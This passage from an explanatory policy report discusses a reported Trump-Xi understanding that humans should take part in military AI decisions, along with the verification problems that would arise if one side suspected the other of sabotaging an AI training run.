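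On 20 November Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also quotes him as saying that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". This would go further than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the Chinese account that Rediff cites mentions only human control of AI in general, not military decisions, so the two governments may understand the commitment differently. The agreement would not rule out an attack on a data centre, because a human could order one.

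None of these accounts mentions attacks by either country on the other's AI projects, though officials may have raised the subject in private. The leaders expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

If Beijing used the incident channel to ask whether American sabotage had caused a training run to fail, a denial alone would prove little, because a guilty government would deny it too. The two sides would need to agree beforehand what evidence to exchange, such as records of how the intruder got in, and how long each would wait for an answer before retaliating.
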